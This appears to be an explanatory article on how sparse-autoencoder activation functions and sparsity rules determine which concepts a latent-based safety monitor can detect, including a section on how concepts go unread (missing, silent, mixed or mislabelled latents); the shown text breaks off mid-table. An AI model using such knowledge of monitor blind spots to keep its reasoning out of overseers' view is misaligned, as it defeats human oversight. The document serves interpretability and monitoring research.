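# How activation functions and sparsity rules in sparse autoencoders decide which concepts can be monitored

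## How a sparse dictionary lets people read a model's concepts

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that represents the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, as a short list of active units out of many thousands or millions. People can often give a unit a plain description, such as "French text" or "insults". The method comes from sparse coding, which neuroscientists used in the 1990s to compare the building blocks of natural images with the responses of cells in the visual cortex. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, applied it to language models in 2023. It could be useful for safety because a monitor could check the units for harmful intent or deception while the model is still writing. What the monitor can detect depends largely on the SAE's activation function, the rule that determines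 which units stay active on a given text and which drop to zero.

### Concepts as directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer computes a vector of numbers called the model activation. In Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, this vector has 2,560 numbers. SAEs usually take it from the residual stream, a running sum to which every layer adds its output. Later layers use this sum to predict the next token.

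Single neurons in a model seldom correspond to single concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a reusable unit of information that stays recognisable from one context to another, whether or not people have a name for it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a neuron that responds to the names of cities in one context and to date formats, fragments of program code or other proper names elsewhere. An alarm on that neuron would be of little use for detecting any one of these.

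The leading explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues explored the idea in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) with tiny networks that had to represent five artificial features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, the network could fit in more of them, but with interference, so a reading of one feature also picked up traces of the others.

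*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through an example with three true features. Their unit-length directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so any two have an inner product of −½. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, a readout along the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the two false readings and leaves the exact answer. If two features are present at strength 1, the readout gives ½, ½ and −1. The ReLU then leaves the right two features, but at half their strength, so a rule that ignored every score below 0.6 would report neither. If all three are present at equal strength, they cancel, and no method can distinguish the result from an empty activation.

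Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues note that neurons can respond to several concepts even when the model has enough neurons to give each concept its own. A related assumption is that each concept corresponds to a straight direction, and that the inner product with this direction measures the concept's strength. This assumption does well in many tests and badly in some. Days of the week, for instance, form a circle in the activations of several models. Every SAE design discussed here gives each latent a single straight direction, so changing the activation function does not remove this mismatch.

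### The encoder, the decoder and the two aims of training

An SAE searches for such directions without any labels. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, give the standard equations. With the intermediate score written out separately, a model activation $x$ passes through three steps:

$$p = W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad z = \sigma(p), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

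Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the encoder direction of one latent, or unit of the SAE. The latent's pre-activation, $p_i$, is the inner product of its encoder direction with the (shifted) model activation, plus a learned offset. The activation function $\sigma$ lets some pre-activations through and sets the rest to zero. The result, $z_i$, is how strongly the latent fires. The decoder multiplies each latent's decoder direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, by $z_i$ and adds up the results to get $\hat{x}$, a reconstruction of the original vector. The full set of decoder directions is the dictionary.

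Training pursues faithful reconstruction and few active latents at once. In the original design the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

where the first term measures the reconstruction error and the second, the L1 penalty, charges for the total strength of the active latents. Charging for their number would be more direct, but the slope of a count is zero almost everywhere, as Barez and colleagues explain, and gradient descent needs a slope to follow. The decoder directions also have to keep a fixed length. Otherwise the SAE could halve every $z_i$, double every direction, and halve the penalty without switching off a single latent. Gated, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs reach sparsity by other rules, from learned thresholds to a fixed quota of active latents.

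Neither term in the loss refers to concepts. The hope is that sparse reconstruction will turn them up as a by-product, and the two usual measures of an SAE only check the reconstruction and the sparsity. L0 is the average number of latents active per token. Explained variance is

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}$$

which equals 1 when the reconstruction is perfect. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, point out that an SAE of infinite width could in theory rebuild every activation perfectly with one active latent and offer no insight into the model; it would amount to a list with a separate entry for each activation. Explained variance is also a poor guide to rare concepts. A concept that appears with probability $p$ at constant strength $s$ has a variance of $p(1-p)s^2$. If it appears on one token in ten thousand, it carries about 1/2,500 of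 the variance of an equally strong concept that appears on half of all tokens, and a dictionary can lose it with hardly a mark on the score. Researchers also count dead latents, those that never or almost never fire on a large sample, because they take up room in the dictionary and detect nothing.

The most important figures for a monitor are recall, the share of true cases it catches, and precision, the share of its alarms that are true. Measuring them takes labelled examples and usually a probe, a simple classifier trained on examples of one concept, most often directly on the model activation. If a probe finds the concept but the latents do not show it, the dictionary has a blind spot. A probe's failure to find a concept is weaker evidence, because a linear readout can miss much of what a ReLU readout recovers. Shi and colleagues describe two independent features that share one axis with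 opposite signs, so that the activation is the first minus the second. When each is present 5 per cent of the time, a ReLU readout recovers about 95 per cent of the variance of each, while the best linear readout recovers 50 per cent, however rare the features are.

### Building a monitor

An engineer who wants a monitor first runs text through the model and records the latent activations on every token. There are then two ways to choose which latents to watch. One is to search descriptions of the latents for terms such as "deception" or "weapons". In the procedure that Karvonen and colleagues use, a language model writes a description of a latent from passages on which it fires, then uses that description to predict which passages in a new set will activate it. The accuracy of these predictions is the latent's interpretability score. The other way is to start from labelled examples, rank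 the latents by how much their average activation differs between text with the concept and text without it, and train a small classifier on the top few.

Mallagundla and Patel (2026), in *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, followed the second route for topics of conversation. They collected latents from the last ten layers of Gemma 3 1B and 4B on a corpus of 10,000 synthetic conversations, about 8.9 million tokens. In the simplest version, they kept 150 of the 16,384 latents in each layer, which gave 1,500 numbers per token, and trained a small classifier to assign each token one of seven business topics from those numbers. A model activation depends only on the current token and those before it, so the classifier trained on finished text also ran, unchanged, on text the model was still writing. The choice of latents mattered a good deal, because a monitor can miss a concept that the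 dictionary captures if its builder leaves out the relevant latent. On the larger model, one classifier scored 87.4 out of 100 (on a measure that combines precision and recall) with the latents of largest total strength, and 96.4 with those that differed most between topics.

The last decision is the alarm level, the score at which the monitor raises an alarm. Lowering it raises recall but usually reduces precision, and the drop is steep for rare concepts. Suppose one token in ten thousand involves harmful intent, and a detector flags 95 per cent of those tokens and one in a thousand harmless ones. Ten thousand tokens then produce about one true alarm and ten false ones, a precision of roughly 9 per cent.

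A probe on the raw model activation can do this job without an SAE if somebody can name the concept beforehand and gather examples of it. Mallagundla and Patel found that classifiers on raw activations were about as accurate as classifiers on latents, but had to be larger. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, accept that SAEs may be worse for detecting known concepts and argue that they are most useful for finding concepts nobody had listed. Early work at the AI company Anthropic considered both uses. In 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues reported in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's series of interpretability papers, that a dictionary for the model Claude 3 Sonnet contained latents for deception, power-seeking and dangerous content. Another study in the series used classifiers trained on latents to separate harmful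 from harmless prompts about bioweapons. Discovery is the more attractive use for safety, but it also makes blind spots hardest to notice, because nobody has the labelled examples that would expose them.

### Four ways a concept goes unread

A concept can be present in the model's activations but invisible to someone monitoring the latents, most simply because the dictionary has no latent for it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that SAEs on language models always have fewer latents than the model has features, although nobody knows how many features a model has. Their benchmark pairs 4,096 latents with 16,384 true features, so at least three quarters of the features lack their own latent. The activation function influences which features are left out, because a latent learns mainly from the tokens on which it fires. A latent that rarely fires therefore rarely improves, and it may stop firing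 altogether.

Showing that a latent is missing is harder in a real model. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) searched a published dictionary for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, for 83 concepts that ranged from astronomy to beekeeping. Bal estimated each concept's direction from eight prompts with the concept and eight without. Only seven concepts had a latent whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the estimated direction, where 1 is a perfect match. The other 76 may lack a latent, or sixteen prompts may be too few to locate a direction.

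A latent can also have the right decoder direction but fail to fire when its concept occurs, because its score does not pass the activation function. An auditor who compares only directions would not notice the failure. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) proves that similarity in decoder direction and similarity in firing pattern can vary independently between two latents, even when the reconstruction is exact. One of Bal's seven matched latents never fired on the prompts for its concept. That is a single case, but Bal found the same failure in a synthetic model with known true features, where 2 of the 22 matched latents in a well-trained SAE never fired, although both had a cosine similarity above 0.999. The failure may also be partial. Karvonen and colleagues describe a latent for words that start with S which could fire on 95 per cent of such words and miss an arbitrary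 5 per cent.

Mixed latents fire for unrelated concepts as well as the intended one. Recall may then be perfect, but the engineer learns very little from an alarm. Mixing is more likely when the dictionary is too narrow, because one latent that blends several correlated concepts can lower the reconstruction error more than a latent for just one of them. Interference also contributes. Where directions overlap, other concepts can raise a latent's score even when its own concept is absent, and the activation function determines how much of that increase gets through. A possible example is a latent in Bal's survey of GPT-2 small that was the nearest match for eight of the 83 concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Being nearest in direction to all eight doesn't mean that the latent fires for all of them, and Bal leaves the cause open.

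Finally, a latent may fire exactly when it should but have the wrong label. People find patterns easily. Shi and colleagues recount a 2021 experiment in which Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons of BERT, an older language model from Google. The annotators saw a common pattern in 80 per cent of these sets, compared with 82 per cent of the sets for random directions and 14 per cent of random collections of sentences. Even a label that names the right subject can mislead. The Anthropic team warned that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things, and a "deception" latent might track any of them. The activation function has little effect on mislabelling. At most, it changes which weakly activating passages the labeller sees.

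The activation function and sparsity rule affect whether a concept's latent is missing, silent or mixed, because they govern which latents learn, which scores count and how much interference gets through. ReLU with an L1 penalty, Gated, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK differ in these respects, so a concept whose latent stays silent under one of them may be mixed with its neighbours under another, or have no latent at all. The concepts that a monitor built on an SAE can reliably detect therefore depend on which of these failures the SAE's design causes, and for which concepts.

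## What each activation function does to a strong, weak or negative signal

Suppose an SAE has four latents and reads two tokens. On token A their pre-activations are 3.0, 1.2, 0.9 and −2.5, and on token B they are 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The negative pre-activation means the model activation points away from the fourth latent's encoder direction. All five designs let the 3.0 through and set the −2.5 to zero. They differ in how they treat weaker pre-activations such as 0.9 and 0.7, which could come from a faint but real concept or from interference between overlapping directions. Training provides no labels to tell these cases apart, so each design applies a general rule, and a monitor that uses the latents inherits that rule's mistakes.

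### ReLU with an L1 penalty

The oldest of the five designs uses the plain ReLU:

$$z_i = \max(p_i,\, 0)$$

ReLU passes every positive score, however small, so on its own it would leave three latents active on token A and all four on token B. The sparsity comes from the L1 penalty, which pushes the encoder's scores down during training until many of the weak ones fall below zero. The penalty also lowers the strong scores, so the latents' activations systematically understate the strength of the signals they detect, an effect called shrinkage.

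A short calculation gives its size. Take a latent that fires alone, with a decoder direction of length 1, on a token where its concept has strength $p$. If the latent's activation is $z$, the reconstruction misses by $p - z$. Halving the squared error keeps the algebra tidy, and the cost is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p - z)^2 + \lambda z$$

The slope of this objective with respect to $z$ is $-(p - z) + \lambda$, which is zero at $z = p - \lambda$. If $p$ is smaller than $\lambda$, the objective rises from $z = 0$ onwards, so its minimum is at zero. The best activation is therefore $\max(p - \lambda, 0)$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a signal of 3.0 shrinks by 17 per cent to 2.5, a signal of 0.7 shrinks by 71 per cent to 0.2, and a signal of 0.4 becomes zero. Without the factor of one half in the objective, the subtraction is $\lambda/2$, so $\lambda$ must be twice as large to give the same result. A trained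 SAE does this subtraction in its encoder, mainly through the learned offset, so the score it computes for the strong signal would already be 2.5.

Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, also concluded that the L1 penalty reduces each activation by a constant amount and eliminates any feature weaker than that amount. Shrinkage also occurs in SAEs trained on real models. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the reconstructed vectors from L1 SAEs were systematically too short, both on a one-layer model and on Pythia-2.8B, a small open model. On the one-layer model, the bias grew with $\lambda$.

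Shrinkage is largely harmless for a monitor that watches a single latent, because subtracting a constant does not change which of two tokens scores higher, and an engineer can lower the alarm threshold to compensate. But no threshold can recover signals that fell to zero. Shrinkage also distorts ratios, which can mislead anyone who compares the strength of a concept in two models. For example, subtracting 0.5 from activations of 3.0 and 1.2 raises the ratio between them from 2.5 to about 3.6.

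Overlap between directions changes how much strength a latent loses. When two latents fire together and their directions have an inner product of $\rho$, each loses $\lambda/(1+\rho)$ by the same calculation, as long as both stay above zero. In the example of three features 120 degrees apart, $\rho$ is −½, so two features that occur together each lose $2\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, two such features at strength 1 both drop to zero, although either would keep half its strength if it occurred alone.

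### Learned thresholds: Gated and JumpReLU

An L1 SAE has no good way to deal with interference. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a latent whose score is high when its concept is present and low, but sometimes still positive, when the concept is absent. A plain ReLU lets the false readings through. A lower offset removes them but also reduces the true readings by the same amount. A separate threshold solves the problem by setting scores below it to zero and leaving scores above it unchanged.

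Google DeepMind researchers developed two designs of this kind in 2024. The Gated SAE came first. Its starting point is that the output of an encoder does two jobs, since it shows whether a latent is active and also how strongly. The L1 penalty is useful for the first job and harmful for the second. A Gated SAE therefore computes two scores for each latent from the same encoder direction $w_i$:

$$g_i = w_i \cdot (x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_i^{\text{gate}}, \qquad m_i = e^{r_i}\, w_i \cdot (x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_i^{\text{mag}}$$

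The latent fires only if the gate score $g_i$ is positive, and its activation is then $\max(m_i, 0)$. The two scores differ only in their offsets and in a learned scale factor, $e^{r_i}$. The training loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i \max(g_i, 0) + \|x - \hat{x}_{\text{frozen}}(\max(g, 0))\|_2^2$$

The first loss term is the ordinary reconstruction error. The second applies the L1 penalty to the gate scores alone. The third, an auxiliary loss, is needed because a gate that is either off or on, like a count of active latents, gives gradient descent no slope to follow, and the penalty by itself would push the gates shut. The auxiliary loss counters this by requiring the gate scores to reconstruct the model activation through a frozen copy of the decoder. Because the copy is frozen, shrinkage in the gate scores does not affect the real dictionary. When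 the researchers let this term update the decoder too, the reconstructions got worse. The extra pass through the decoder increases the computation in each training step by half.

The gate scores still shrink, but only their sign matters. For a latent that fires alone, the auxiliary loss and the penalty together have the same form as the earlier calculation, so the best gate score is the signal minus a constant, and the gate opens when the signal exceeds that constant. At a penalty equivalent to $\lambda = 0.5$, a signal of 0.7 registers as 0.7 instead of 0.2, but a signal of 0.4 is still lost, as in the L1 design. In this idealised case, gating restores the surviving signals to full strength but doesn't recover any that the penalty removed.

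A little algebra turns the Gated encoder into a simpler one. The gate score is positive exactly when $m_i$ exceeds $b_i^{\text{mag}} - e^{r_i} b_i^{\text{gate}}$. The two scores therefore amount to one score and one threshold, which is the rule that a JumpReLU SAE uses directly:

$$z_i = \begin{cases} p_i & \text{if } p_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Each latent has its own learned threshold, $\theta_i$. The difference lies in training. A JumpReLU SAE drops the L1 penalty and the auxiliary loss, and its loss charges a flat price for each active latent, whatever its strength:

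$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_0$$

where $\|z\|_0$ is the number of active latents on the token. For a single latent (with the squared error halved again), keeping a signal of strength $p$ costs $\lambda$, and dropping it costs $\tfrac12 p^2$. Keeping it is cheaper when $p$ is above $\sqrt{2\lambda}$. A price of 0.5 gives a threshold of 1.0, so a signal of 1.2 stays at 1.2 and one of 0.9 disappears. Strong signals lose nothing because a larger activation costs no more than a small one.

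Training the thresholds takes some care. If $\theta_i$ moves from 1.00 to 1.01, nothing changes on a given token unless its score happens to lie in that gap, so the slope of the loss is zero on almost every token. Averaged over all tokens, however, the loss does change smoothly, since some scores always fall in the gap. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues worked out the slope of this average:

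$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \Big( \mathbb{E}\big[\, 2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x}) \,\big|\, p_i = \theta_i \big] - \lambda \Big)\, q_i(\theta_i)$$

Here $d_i$ is the latent's decoder direction, and $q_i(\theta_i)$ is the density of its scores at the threshold, which measures how common borderline tokens are. The first term in the large brackets is the reconstruction error added by switching the latent off on those tokens, and $\lambda$ is the sparsity penalty this removes. If $\lambda$ is larger than the first term, gradient descent raises the threshold.

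To estimate this slope from a batch of tokens, the training code treats the step as if it sloped near the threshold. To calculate how the number of active latents changes with $\theta_i$, it uses $-1/\varepsilon$ for any score within $\varepsilon/2$ of the threshold and zero for the rest. This substitution is called a straight-through estimate. The original work used a narrow window of width $\varepsilon = 0.001$, on data scaled to a mean squared size of 1. A narrower window makes the estimate noisier, since fewer scores fall inside it, and a wider one makes it more biased.

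In this procedure, the L0 penalty affects only the thresholds, while the reconstruction error alone trains the encoder and decoder directions. The thresholds move only in response to borderline tokens. A latent for a rare concept may have few of these, so its threshold may adjust slowly and noisily, though the equation doesn't determine whether it will end up too high or too low.

In practice, the original recipe has a reputation for being hard to use. *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, reports that it needed about two billion tokens, and that for the first billion or more the number of active latents hardly responded to the penalty. The post recommends the variant that Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, described at Anthropic. That variant lets the straight-through slope reach the encoder as well as the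 thresholds, and it replaces the flat price with

$$\lambda \sum_i \tanh(4 z_i)$$

for decoder directions of length 1. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises steeply from zero and levels off at 1. An activation of 0.1 costs 0.38 times $\lambda$, one of 0.5 costs 0.96 times $\lambda$, and one of 3.0 costs the full $\lambda$. The charge thus behaves like an L1 penalty for very weak signals and like a count for strong ones, which escape nearly all the shrinkage. Another small term raises the scores of silent latents so that fewer of them die.

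### Quotas: TopK and BatchTopK

A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty. Its activation function keeps the $k$ highest scores on each token and sets the rest to zero:

$$z_i = \begin{cases} p_i & \text{if } p_i \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest on this token} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The main training loss for a TopK SAE is just the reconstruction error, $\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$, usually with a small term added to revive dead latents. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) brought the design to language-model SAEs from earlier work on autoencoders. It avoids shrinking the surviving activations and lets the researcher set L0 directly instead of trying different penalties. The paper's code also applies a ReLU in case fewer than $k$ scores are positive, but this made no visible difference to training because the largest scores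 were almost always positive.

TopK keeps $k$ latents for every token, whether the token carries many concepts or almost none. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) relaxes this quota. During training, its rule pools the scores from a batch of $n$ tokens and keeps the $n \times k$ highest, so the average is still $k$ latents per token, but individual tokens can have more or fewer. In one trained SAE, the number ranged from a single latent to more than 80. Many of the lowest counts came from the marker that opens each text, before the model has processed any of the text. A TopK SAE would still have to use $k$ latents there.

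A batch rule is awkward for a monitor, because the reading on one token would depend on which other tokens the computer happened to process at the same time. After training, Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace it with a single threshold for all latents. They record the smallest activation that survives in each of many batches and take the average:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{\text{batches}}\big[\min\{z_{ij} : z_{ij} > 0\}\big]$$

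where $z_{ij}$ is the activation of latent $j$ on token $i$. From then on, the SAE works like a JumpReLU SAE in which every latent has the same threshold. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) follows the same procedure and describes the threshold rule as equivalent to the batch rule. That is only roughly true of a single token. If tokens A and B form a batch and $k$ is 2, the four highest scores are 3.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.8, and the smallest survivor is 0.8. Suppose the smallest survivor in a second batch is 0.94. The average is 0.87, so the 0.8 on token B, which counted during training, goes unread when the monitor runs.

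### The designs as different prices for activity

ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK look like separate inventions, but a single calculation leads to all three. Sparse coding, the older method behind SAEs, takes a dictionary $D$ and looks for the sparse list of activations that best rebuilds each vector. It minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|x - (Dz + b)\|_2^2 + \lambda R(z)$$

where $b$ is an offset and $R$ is a penalty that favours short lists. A standard algorithm, the proximal gradient method, alternates two steps. The first moves $z$ in the direction that reduces the reconstruction error. The second replaces the result with the nearby list that offers the best trade between staying close and paying a low penalty.

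Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, start this algorithm from $z = 0$ and stop after one round. The first step then gives $D^{\top}(x - b)$, an inner product with each dictionary direction plus a constant, which is the form of an SAE's pre-activations. They let training choose the weights and offsets in this expression. The second step is the activation function, and its shape depends only on the penalty:

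| Penalty | Result for a score $p$ | Design |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda$ for each unit of activation (L1) | $\max(p - \lambda, 0)$ | ReLU with a shift |
| $\lambda$ for each active latent (L0) | $p$ if $p \geq \sqrt{2\lambda}$, otherwise 0 | JumpReLU |
| Nothing for up to $k$ active latents, and an infinite price beyond that | $p$ if among the $k$ largest, otherwise 0 | TopK |

The argument extends to BatchTopK if the limit applies to a whole batch instead of each token. It applies less directly to the Gated SAE, which has the same kind of threshold as JumpReLU but sets it through an L1 penalty on a separate score.

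In all three rows, the penalty is also infinite for negative activations. The −2.5 on token A therefore becomes zero, the nearest permitted value, even though it is the second most extreme score on that token. Some designs keep negative scores, such as AbsTopK, which Zhu and colleagues propose. In the five standard designs, a monitor can detect this signal only if the dictionary contains another latent that points in the opposite direction.

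Zhu and colleagues' result explains the shape of each rule but doesn't show that the rule finds the right concepts. One round of the algorithm gives the exact answer when the dictionary directions are all at right angles, which is impossible if there are more directions than dimensions. Training can make up for some of the error by adjusting the encoder. The thresholds in a trained SAE may also differ from those in the table, since a JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent and an ordinary ReLU SAE learns its shift as an offset.

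### Two tokens under five rules

The table applies each rule to the same scores. Rules with a penalty use 0.5 (with the squared error halved), and rules with a quota use two latents per token. The Gated row uses a threshold of 0.5, which comes from the idealised case where a latent fires alone. The BatchTopK row shows the batch rule used in training.

| Rule | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-activations | 3.0, 1.2, 0.9, −2.5 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.3, 0.1 |
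| ReLU with L1 | 2.5, 0.7, 0.4, 0 | 0.3, 0.2, 0, 0 |
| Gated | 3.0, 1.2, 0.9, 0 | 0.8, 0.7, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 1.0 | 3.0, 1.2, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| TopK | 3.0, 1.2, 0, 0 | 0.8, 0.7, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK | 3.0, 1.2, 0.9, 0 | 0.8, 0, 0, 0 |

JumpReLU gives no reading on token B, partly because its settings here are stricter than those of the other designs. It has one active latent per token on average, against two for TopK and BatchTopK and 2.5 for the L1 and Gated designs. With a threshold of 0.75 instead of 1.0, JumpReLU would give exactly the same readings as BatchTopK. Comparisons between designs are therefore informative only at equal L0, and a published dictionary that misses faint signals may just have a high threshold.

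Other differences remain even when L0 is equal. Suppose the second latent detects a concept that is always faint, and the first picks up a lot of interference. JumpReLU can learn a threshold of 0.6 for the second latent and 1.0 for the first. It would then keep the second latent's 0.7 on token B and drop the first latent's 0.8. BatchTopK cannot do this because it applies one threshold to all latents, and any threshold low enough to pass 0.7 also passes 0.8. JumpReLU training may not find such thresholds, though, especially for latents with few borderline tokens.

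TopK has a problem of its own, in that the fate of a score depends on the other scores on the token. The third latent has a score of 0.9 on token A and goes unread because two others are higher. The second latent has only 0.7 on token B and registers. If the third latent detected harmful intent, the monitor would miss it on a token crowded with other concepts and catch a weaker case on a quiet one. No adjustment of the alarm level helps, since the recorded activation on token A is zero. The threshold designs give the same reading for the same score, whatever the other latents do, and so does BatchTopK once the global threshold is in place. (Other concepts can still affect the score itself through interference.)

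The table does not show which readings are correct. If the scores on token B are interference, JumpReLU is correct to set them to zero, and TopK has produced two false readings because it keeps a fixed number of latents. If they come from a faint concept, JumpReLU has missed it. Gao and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that many weak activations in ReLU SAEs are spurious. They automatically described each latent by short patterns of tokens, then checked the descriptions on new text. At similar L0, the share of activations that the descriptions covered was more than 1.5 times as large for TopK latents as for ReLU latents, with only slightly lower precision. Cutting off weak scores thus seems to make latents easier to describe. But the method tests whether a simple pattern accounts for a latent's activity, so activations caused by a subtle concept with no fixed wording would also appear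 spurious.

### The original claims and the designs in use

The researchers who proposed these designs mostly argued that they reconstruct activations better. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues compared Gated SAEs with L1 SAEs whose dictionaries were 50 per cent wider, to offset the extra compute needed to train Gated SAEs. At equal L0, the Gated SAEs reconstructed activations more faithfully at every site tested in three models of up to 7 billion parameters. At many sites, they needed half as many active latents for the same reconstruction quality. Human raters found both kinds of latent about equally interpretable.

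One control experiment in the Gated SAE paper is more relevant to monitoring than the headline result. It froze the encoder and decoder directions of a trained L1 SAE and trained only a new scale and offset for each latent's magnitude. This corrected the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap to the Gated SAE. The L1 penalty had therefore led to worse directions as well as lower readings, so an engineer cannot repair an old L1 dictionary just by scaling the readings up.

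Gao and colleagues found that TopK had a lower reconstruction error than ReLU at equal L0 and about the same error as Gated, and that its advantage over ReLU grew with dictionary size. They then trained a TopK SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues later reported that JumpReLU consistently beat Gated on Gemma 2 9B, and matched or slightly beat TopK. Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. It also beat JumpReLU in every comparison on GPT-2 small. On Gemma, BatchTopK had a lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU, but when the researchers put the reconstructions back into the model, it harmed the model's predictions less than JumpReLU only at the smallest quota, 16 latents per token.

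In each case the researchers' own new design won, and small differences in tuning could account for some of the narrower margins. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later trained all five designs on GPT-2 small as baselines for another method, but its results don't settle the order. With 3,072 latents, TopK and BatchTopK had errors of 0.014 on web text, compared with 0.051 for JumpReLU, 0.064 for ReLU and 0.078 for Gated. With 6,144 latents, TopK's error rose to 0.059 and JumpReLU was ahead at 0.050. Wider dictionaries should normally reduce the error, but Gated's also rose, to 0.489 with 24,576 latents, so the results probably reflect training difficulties as much as the designs themselves. Losing a rare concept barely changes the average reconstruction error, and none of these rankings shows which design a monitor should use.

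By 2026 the two large public collections had settled on different rules. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, released JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Their recipe differs from the original in its penalty, which charges for departures from a target number of active latents, $L^{\star}$:

$$\lambda\, \frac{2}{L^{\star}} \big(\|z\|_0 - L^{\star}\big)^2$$

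The researcher can therefore set L0 more or less directly, as with TopK, and the penalty pushes activity up when too few latents fire. The targets range from 10 to 150 active latents, so whether a faint concept registers may depend on which file in the collection is used. A second penalty discourages latents from firing very often. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the training also used a version of the Matryoshka loss, which trains the first part of the dictionary to rebuild the activation on its own. These additions make it hard to attribute the behaviour of a Gemma Scope 2 latent to JumpReLU alone.

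Alibaba's Qwen Team chose TopK for *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which provides SAEs for all layers of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. The SAEs have dictionaries of roughly 32,000 to 128,000 latents and keep 50 or 100 of them per token. Whether a monitor that uses these SAEs directly detects a concept therefore depends partly on the other concepts in the same token.

Researchers who train their own SAEs often choose BatchTopK, and the LessWrong post attributes this choice to its ease of training. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK and a version of JumpReLU on models from GPT-2 to Gemma 2 9B. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares both with ReLU and a Matryoshka version of BatchTopK on models that include Qwen3-8B. Such studies now include the L1 design mainly for comparison, and Wang and colleagues use the Gated SAE in the same way.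 However, many earlier findings about what SAEs miss come from L1 dictionaries, and they apply to current dictionaries only where shrinkage was not the cause.

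## Which arrangements of concepts each design can separate

The receptive field of a latent is the set of model activations on which it fires. Each model activation is a point in space, and a concept is a cloud of these points. A latent detects a concept cleanly if its receptive field covers that cloud and no other. The activation function limits the shapes that receptive fields can take, so a design may be unable to isolate some concepts in a single latent, however long it is trained.

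In a ReLU SAE, every latent's receptive field is a half-space. The pre-activation is an inner product plus an offset, so the points where it equals zero form a flat boundary, and the latent fires everywhere on one side. The threshold in a JumpReLU SAE moves this boundary but keeps it flat. The boundary is also flat in a Gated SAE, because its encoder reduces to one score and one threshold, and in a BatchTopK SAE once a global threshold replaces the batch rule.

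A TopK latent fires only where its score is positive and fewer than $k$ other latents score higher, so competing latents can remove parts of its half-space. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with a single number $x$ as input, $k = 2$, and three latents with scores $1$, $x + 2$ and $2 - x$. At $x = -2$ the scores are 1, 0 and 4, so the first latent ranks second and fires. At $x = 2$ they are 1, 4 and 0, and it fires again. At $x = 0$ they are 1, 2 and 2, so it does not fire. Its receptive field therefore has a gap in the middle, which a single flat boundary cannot produce.

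In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) worked out which arrangements of concepts suit each shape. They call these arrangements the implicit assumptions of a design, because its latents can isolate concepts only where the assumptions hold.

| Design | Receptive field | What it assumes about concepts | Copes with curved boundaries | Copes with concepts of unequal dimension |
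|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Half-space | A flat boundary can split each one off | No | Yes |
| JumpReLU | Half-space | A flat boundary can split each one off | No | Yes |
| TopK | Union of pyramids | They lie at different angles and have equal dimension | Partly | No |

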